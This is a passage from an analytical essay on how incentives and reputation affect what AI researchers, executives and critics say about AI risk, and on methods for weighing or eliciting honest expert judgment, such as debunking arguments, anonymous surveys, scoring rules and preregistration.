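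Whether alarm makes an AI company more valuable is harder to establish. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that both it and OpenAI would have to disclose risks to investors in their prospectuses, perhaps including existential ones. Talk of extinction may impress some investors, but it also gives politicians a reason to restrict the product. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Axios's reporters spoke for months with dozens of people inside these companies and found them increasingly frightened. Frightened people can still profit from voicing their fears, but the critics haven't shown that profit is the motive.

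### Loyalties among the worried and the sceptical

People who worry about AI also care what their friends think. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes current and former lab employees comparing their estimates of the chance of extinction, some under 10 per cent and some over 50. The writer sees this as the habit of a "very strange niche community" that puts numbers on things nobody knows how to calculate. Some of them probably do give numbers to fit in, but this can't be the whole explanation, because many researchers outside that community gave similar answers in anonymous surveys.

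Safety researchers have livelihoods at stake too. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers, funding and prestige depend on developing AI will find it hard to accept that it is dangerous. By the same reasoning, safety researchers will find it hard to accept that the danger is small. LawZero's backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which fund work on existential risk. The podcast page for Wiblin's interview with Bengio advertises jobs at both LawZero and Coefficient Giving. Such ties are not improper, and small fields often have them, but a researcher who decided that the risk was negligible would be implying that colleagues and funders were wasting their time.

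Loyalty among worried people doesn't always make them more cautious. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing ahead. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and rivals are reckless can conclude that the responsible thing is to build it first.

Sceptics have audiences of their own. Talking Points Memo observed that left-leaning critics of AI had mostly dismissed what Coxon said by reflex, as another attempt by the industry to scare people. But Gary Marcus, whose reputation rests on doubting what AI companies say, called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible, though he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. This may not have put his reputation at much risk, since readers who distrust those companies would have been glad to hear that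 the companies' own staff distrusted them too.

### The executives' softened job forecasts

In 2025 both Altman and Amodei predicted that AI would eliminate large numbers of jobs. They sounded much calmer by the time their companies were preparing to sell shares. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes Altman as saying he was "delighted to be wrong". AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs by then than he had expected. Amodei now described automation as a way to make workers more productive. He said that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent.

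The Decoder hints in its opening line that the share offerings were the reason. But the expected evidence had also failed to appear. The Yale Budget Lab had found no major shifts so far in the jobs most exposed to AI. Another study found that programmers, writers and others in exposed jobs had begun to struggle before ChatGPT came out.

The change in evidence explains Altman's revision better than it explains Amodei's. Altman said what he had expected and admitted that it hadn't happened, as an honest forecaster should. Amodei's best-known forecast, from May 2025, was that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. (The Decoder leaves out "entry-level".) That forecast had until 2030 to come true, so a quiet first year was only weak evidence against it.

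His new argument doesn't depend on recent job figures, either. If AI does nine tenths of a job, one person can do the work of ten, so employment will hold steady only if customers want ten times as much. If they want three times as much, seven in ten jobs disappear. Demand may grow enough, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because he overlooked this possibility. But Amodei would need to give a reason to expect that much growth.

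The timing doesn't show why the two men's forecasts became less gloomy, because the disappointing evidence and the plans to sell shares came at the same time. If their forecasts become gloomy again once the shares are on sale, with no new evidence about jobs, the share offerings will look like the better explanation.

The episode also counts against the simplest theory of hype, that executives make frightening predictions to raise their companies' valuations. If such predictions raised valuations, the executives should have kept making them until the shares were sold. A critic could reply that predictions of extinction impress investors while predictions of unemployment anger voters. That may be true, but anyone who uses hype to explain both alarm and reassurance needs to specify in advance which one to expect.

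### Incentives by role

The table shows what reputation may reward in each role. The third column lists reports and on-the-record statements, and the last column lists what people infer from them.

| Role | Statements reputation may reward | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | The danger is remote and the benefits are near | Senior researchers told Yampolskiy they were worried about funding | Tribalism explains most academic scepticism |
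| Company researcher | Nothing critical of the employer | OpenAI's exit agreements put vested shares at risk; six signatories of the 2024 letter withheld their names | Many more are afraid and silent; since September 2026, colleagues have rewarded candour |
| Executive | The industry is moving too fast, but this company is responsible | Amodei described Coxon's criticism as aimed at the industry; he and Altman softened their job forecasts before planned share offerings | Alarm raises valuations; the offerings caused the softening |
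| Safety researcher | The danger is serious and research can reduce it | Funders concerned with existential risk support LawZero | A researcher who decided the risk was tiny would lose money and friends |
| Public critic | The companies are exaggerating | Talking Points Memo saw critics dismiss Coxon by reflex; Marcus partly agreed with him | Readers would desert a critic who came to share the fear |

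Most of the documented examples show people under pressure, but few show anyone giving in to it. The clearest exceptions are the people who withheld their names, though they still chose to publish the letter.

Many people also have more than one role. Hubinger works for Anthropic, which is about to sell shares, and he is a safety researcher whose colleagues expect him to be frank about danger. He replied to Coxon that AI might well kill everyone and that Anthropic was trying its best, which suited both roles. He may simply believe both claims, and we can't tell from his job whether he does.

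## How far to discount an expert with a reputation to protect

When listeners can't tell whether experts like Hubinger are sincere, they may be tempted to ignore them, on the grounds that people in that position would say the same thing anyway. Philosophers call this debunking. Applied to an expert who makes some claim X, the argument runs:

1. The expert gains from saying X.
2. The expert would have said X whether or not it was true.
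3. If someone would have said X whether or not it was true, their saying it is no evidence for X.
4. So the expert's statement is no evidence for X.

The third step is sound, because if an expert is equally likely to say X whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement is no evidence for X. The first step, that the expert gains by saying X, is often easy to establish, since anyone can find out who owns shares or who funds a laboratory. The argument depends mainly on the second step, that the expert would say X even if it were false, and this doesn't follow from the first. Surgeons who charge for each operation gain by recommending one, but many of them still send patients home without surgery.

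### How to show that someone is biased

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, thinks people have good reason to dismiss opponents as biased less often than they suppose. We could dismiss anyone who ever disagreed with us if it were enough to reason that we are right, that our opponent is as clever and well informed as we are, and that only bias can explain the mistake. We may be able to dismiss people who think the Earth is flat on the grounds that only bias could lead someone to reject such strong evidence, but the evidence on AI risk isn't that strong in either direction.

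A better method is to point to something that usually biases people. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Suppose you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional contest judge, trained not to favour his own students, you can no longer assume he is biased. Similarly, you can't assume that a company scientist is biased because they own shares if they also have a record of publishing results that embarrassed the company.

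The best evidence for the second premise comes from comparing people who have a stake in the answer with people who don't. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001; not the Goldman who interviewed Bengio) cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

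If the non-profit studies were always right and both groups studied equally good drugs, then 38 per cent of the companies' drugs deserved an unfavourable report, and at most about one in eight of those got one. Bad drugs would have escaped an unfavourable report about 87 per cent of the time and good drugs every time. The lack of an unfavourable report would then be only about 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, which makes it almost worthless as evidence that a drug is good. But companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising, and then their reports deserve more trust than this.

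### Motives and arguments

Even a successful debunking argument only reduces how much weight an expert's word deserves. If the expert also gives an argument that other people can check, the expert's motive doesn't affect whether that argument is sound, as in Kelly's example of Cebes. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, note that debunking arguments seem at first to commit the genetic fallacy of confusing how people came to hold a belief with whether it is justified.

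Sometimes the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, says he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. Likewise, a safety researcher may believe AI is dangerous partly because of experiments he has run and partly because his friends believe it. Showing that his friends influenced him doesn't make the experiments weaker evidence.

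Debunking also works equally well against everyone in the AI dispute, since every role brings its own incentives. If having something to gain made a statement worthless, listeners would have to ignore all the experts and keep the opinion they started with. In practice people debunk selectively. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American. Ballantyne concludes that because we can't debunk our opponents as often as we would like, their disagreement should often make us less confident.

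### What a warning reveals about the speaker

Instead of asking only whether an expert has a motive, a listener can ask how often people with each belief would make the statement. Imagine a field in which experts either warn about a technology or reassure the public, and count silence as reassurance. Warning is costly, so only 30 per cent of the worried experts do it, along with 3 per cent of the unworried ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

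A worried expert is then ten times as likely as an unworried one to give a warning. Reassurance is weaker evidence, because 97 per cent of unworried experts give it and so do 70 per cent of worried ones, a ratio of only about 1.4. A listener who started at even odds that an expert was privately worried would be 91 per cent sure of it after hearing a warning, but would still put the chance at 42 per cent after hearing reassurance.

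Now suppose that audiences begin to reward warnings with attention or money, and that 20 per cent of unworried experts start giving them.

| Situation | Worried experts who warn | Unworried experts who warn | Ratio by which a warning favours worry | Ratio by which reassurance favours its absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning is costly | 30% | 3% | 10 | 1.4 |
| Rewards draw in the unworried | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
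| Rewards draw in both groups | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2 |

Critics who call warnings hype have the second row in mind. But rewards for warning should also encourage worried experts who had kept quiet to speak up, as in the third row, and in that case reassurance becomes more informative than before. So critics need to show that unworried people are giving warnings, not just that warnings are now rewarded.

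A statement against interest is convincing because few people would accept a loss to say something they don't believe. Coxon's resignation, which cost him his Anthropic shares, belongs nearer the first row than the second. The next person to resign may expect more attention and so deserve a slightly lower ratio. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from people whose colleagues expect them to be worried. If a safety researcher says publicly that the danger is small, that is stronger evidence of the speaker's own view than the same words from a company's press office.

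These ratios measure only what the speaker believes. To learn about the danger itself, a listener also has to know how well experts' worries track it. Suppose that 60 per cent of experts would be worried if the danger were real and 40 per cent would be worried if it weren't. When warning is costly, the chance that a given expert warns is:

- If the danger is real: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.192
- If it isn't: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.138

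The warning that favoured private worry by 10 to 1 favours real danger by a ratio of only 0.192 / 0.138, or about 1.4. If rewards lead unworried experts to warn too, the ratio falls to about 1.1. Even a listener who could read the expert's mind would get a ratio of no more than 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. In this example, then, proving that experts are sincere does little to settle whether they are right, and their motives matter less than how well their worry tracks real danger.

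### Choosing between experts

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's technical claims, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this a fair, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, polished answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those. Judged by whether he answered objections, Drexler did well against Smalley on fingers, but onlookers would have learned little about whether anyone could build an assembler.

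Counting experts can mislead when they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing. For two experts, the combined likelihood ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by:

P(second agrees, given that the first endorses the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first endorses the claim and it is false)

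Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first expert endorses the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true. If the second expert agrees with the first 90 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true, their agreement multiplies that ratio by 0.9 / 0.9 and leaves it at 4. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If the second expert checks the reasoning and would agree 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true but 45 per cent when it is false, the ratio doubles to 8. The number of signatures on an open letter about AI therefore matters less than the number of signatories who worked out their views for themselves.

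Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers might count, for example, when they chose their leader carefully. If a student compared several teachers before deciding whom to believe, her choice gives an outsider some evidence about the teacher. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because careful students would more often follow a teacher who is right. But the possibility of a careful choice is still a reason not to dismiss people just because they learned their views from someone else.

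Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a question that only experts can answer now may be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2000 few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such questions must know something about the subject. Some forecasts about AI test scores can now be checked this way, but forecasts about extinction can't yet, and accuracy on the first seems to be little guide to accuracy on the second.

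*Misplaced trust in expertise* uses the term "rogue experts" for competent people who persistently make claims in their own field without adequate evidence. Such people would pass most of Goldman's tests and still mislead. Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in medicine in 2008, later made wild claims about Covid-19 vaccines. His credentials gave laypeople some reason to believe him.

A rogue expert claims much more than the evidence supports, which is different from simply being wrong. Giovanni Schiaparelli was wrong when he reported straight markings on Mars in 1877, but his report was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell was a rogue expert because he later insisted that intelligent aliens had dug irrigation channels there, when trained astronomers could already see that he had gone too far. Laypeople can sometimes notice this difference by checking whether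 an expert mentions contrary evidence and admits doubt. Someone who says that AI will certainly kill everyone, or that it certainly won't, is probably claiming too much.

Laypeople may not gain much from any of these methods. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that Goldman had good reasons for asking novices to judge the experts instead of the issue, but doubts that novices who try to settle such disputes reliably end up with better justified beliefs. Goldman himself was neither hopeful nor despairing about novices' prospects.

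### Experts outside their field

An expert's credentials also matter less when the question lies outside their field. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies found otherwise. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls this trespassing, or passing judgment in a field where one lacks the evidence or skills to judge well.

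Trespassing is easy to miss when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, which takes geology and climate science as well as palaeontology to answer. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is another. Machine-learning researchers may know best what a system can do, but the answer also depends on computer security, economics and how governments respond to warnings. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed mainly because he didn't know enough about hospitals.

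Experts who trespass on another field can defend themselves by saying that it has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence is conclusive, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks they can rarely justify any of these. He says that people often fail to transfer skills between fields and wrongly believe they have succeeded, though skills do sometimes carry over. In one experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth.

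He advises experts either to learn the other field or to answer a narrower question. They can also make conditional claims. A computer scientist might say that if nobody could switch off a certain system, it would probably do serious damage, and leave others to judge whether anyone could. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) discusses a related guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, that experts should qualify what they say outside their field when listeners might take it for expert testimony.

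Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that they also need good judgment about when to defer, and to whom. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne overlooks the benefits of trespassing and never explains who decides which field a question belongs to. Deciding who counts as an expert is a serious difficulty for AI risk. If only safety researchers count as experts on the danger, most experts will be worried, because worry drew many of them to the subject. A panel limited to people who build AI systems would consist of people who decided that building them was acceptable.

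### Whether to trust younger researchers more

People sometimes advise outsiders to give extra weight to junior researchers in a long-running dispute, since they have spent less time defending a position in public. This advice is partly sound. Suppose a professor has championed a claim for fifteen years and, to use invented figures, would keep doing so 95 per cent of the time if the newer evidence supported it and 80 per cent of the time if it didn't. Her continued support is only about 1.2 times as likely (0.95 / 0.80) if the newer evidence supports the claim as if it doesn't, so an outsider learns little about that evidence from it. Her giving up the claim would be stronger evidence against it, because she is four times as likely (0.20 / 0.05) to do so if the newer evidence doesn't support it as if it does.

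But that is a reason to discount people who have committed themselves publicly, and they may not be old. The studies of Planck's principle found that age is a poor guide to who accepts a new theory, and young experts can have more to fear from standing out, as young security analysts do. Junior researchers depend on senior ones for jobs, so they may be closer to Goldman's reflectors than to independent judges. They also know less, and many have recently chosen their subject because it was fashionable.

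One compromise is to trust people who have studied a question for several years but less than a couple of decades. This is plausible but seems to be a guess, and it would be awkward to apply to AI, where someone with thirty years in the field can still be new to large language models. It is more useful to check what an expert has already said in public than how old they are.

### Asking experts anonymously

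We could try to reduce the pressure on experts instead of guessing how much to discount what they say. The obvious way is to hide their names, but anonymity doesn't always make people fully candid. In a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously about dubious research practices. They told some of them that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity, and 1.7 per cent of that group admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others.

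The donation depended on a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Scoring doesn't require the correct answer, so researchers could use the method for questions about the distant future. But it only rewards people for reporting what they think, and a whole field can sincerely believe something false.

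Employees who don't trust a promise of anonymity can answer a sensitive question with the help of a coin. Everyone tosses one in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 per cent did so because their coin landed heads, and the other 10 per cent came from the half who told the truth. So about 20 per cent of all employees would truthfully say yes, and nobody can tell which ones. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared methods like this with the actual result of a Mississippi referendum on abortion. Direct questions greatly understated the vote against the measure, and the indirect methods came much closer.

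AI companies could cheaply run an anonymous survey to find out how many of their employees are privately afraid of AI. It wouldn't remove motivated reasoning, because people who sincerely hold a biased belief would give the same answer anonymously. Anonymity also makes it harder to check anyone's track record, unless the organisers keep the names and score the answers later.

### Scoring forecasts

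Under a good scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes a risk is 10 per cent and says so expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.090. If she says 1 per cent to sound sensible, she expects about 0.098. The difference is so small that even a slight gain in reputation could outweigh it, and it would become clear only over a great many forecasts.

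Scoring gives forecasters no incentive to be accurate about extinction, because nobody would be left to penalise those who said it couldn't happen. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore say zero. A catastrophe that people could survive may still happen only once, or too late for the score to matter. Calibration also has little meaning for a single event, since one outcome can't show whether 10 per cent was a better estimate than 1 per cent.

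Forecasting researchers have tried rewarding people for predicting what another skilled group will say about such questions. Their predictions can be scored immediately, but the method could encourage herding, because a forecaster with an unusual insight would score higher by leaving it out.

### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Experts find it harder to explain away a result if they have already said what it would mean. Medicine offers some evidence that such commitments matter. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After that, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the treatments, but a drop this large suggests that researchers had been too free to choose which result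 to emphasise.

Experts who commit to a test don't have to give up their theory if it fails. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on predictions in advance, and a team that favoured neither theory tested the predictions on 256 people. When the team published the results in 2025, both theories had failed some of the tests, and supporters of each explained the failures in ways that were consistent with their theory. They may have been right to do so, for the reasons Duhem gave. It would have helped if they had also said beforehand how much each failure should lower their confidence.

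For distant dangers, the harder problem is finding a result that will arrive in time and that both sides think matters. Worried and sceptical forecasters searched together for such a result on AI, but even their best candidate would have closed only a small part of the gap between them. An expert can also set a clear condition that would be met too late to be useful, for example by promising to worry once an AI has killed a million people.

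### Making experts explain their reasoning

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that making people justify their judgments often doesn't improve those judgments. People tend to shift towards their audience's views when they know them, and to defend what they said if they have already committed themselves. Accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion, and when they don't know the audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for a justification, and more concerned with how people reason than with what they conclude.

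In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people invested in a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less additional money into it than those who expected to be judged on the results. This suggests that holding experts responsible for outcomes can make them more stubborn.

But a much longer test had a different result. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters who had to explain their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Perhaps people defend a single decision that failed, but learn when many of their decisions are scored over a long period.

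With AI catastrophe, there is no series of past results to learn from, so an audience can only judge experts' reasoning. It can check whether they considered the best opposing argument, and whether they were as strict with studies they liked as with those they didn't. But without results, it can't learn which habits of reasoning lead to the truth on this question, and it may end up rewarding whoever sounds most thorough. A legislative committee whose members have already announced what they think of AI is a particularly poor audience, because every witness knows which answer will please them.
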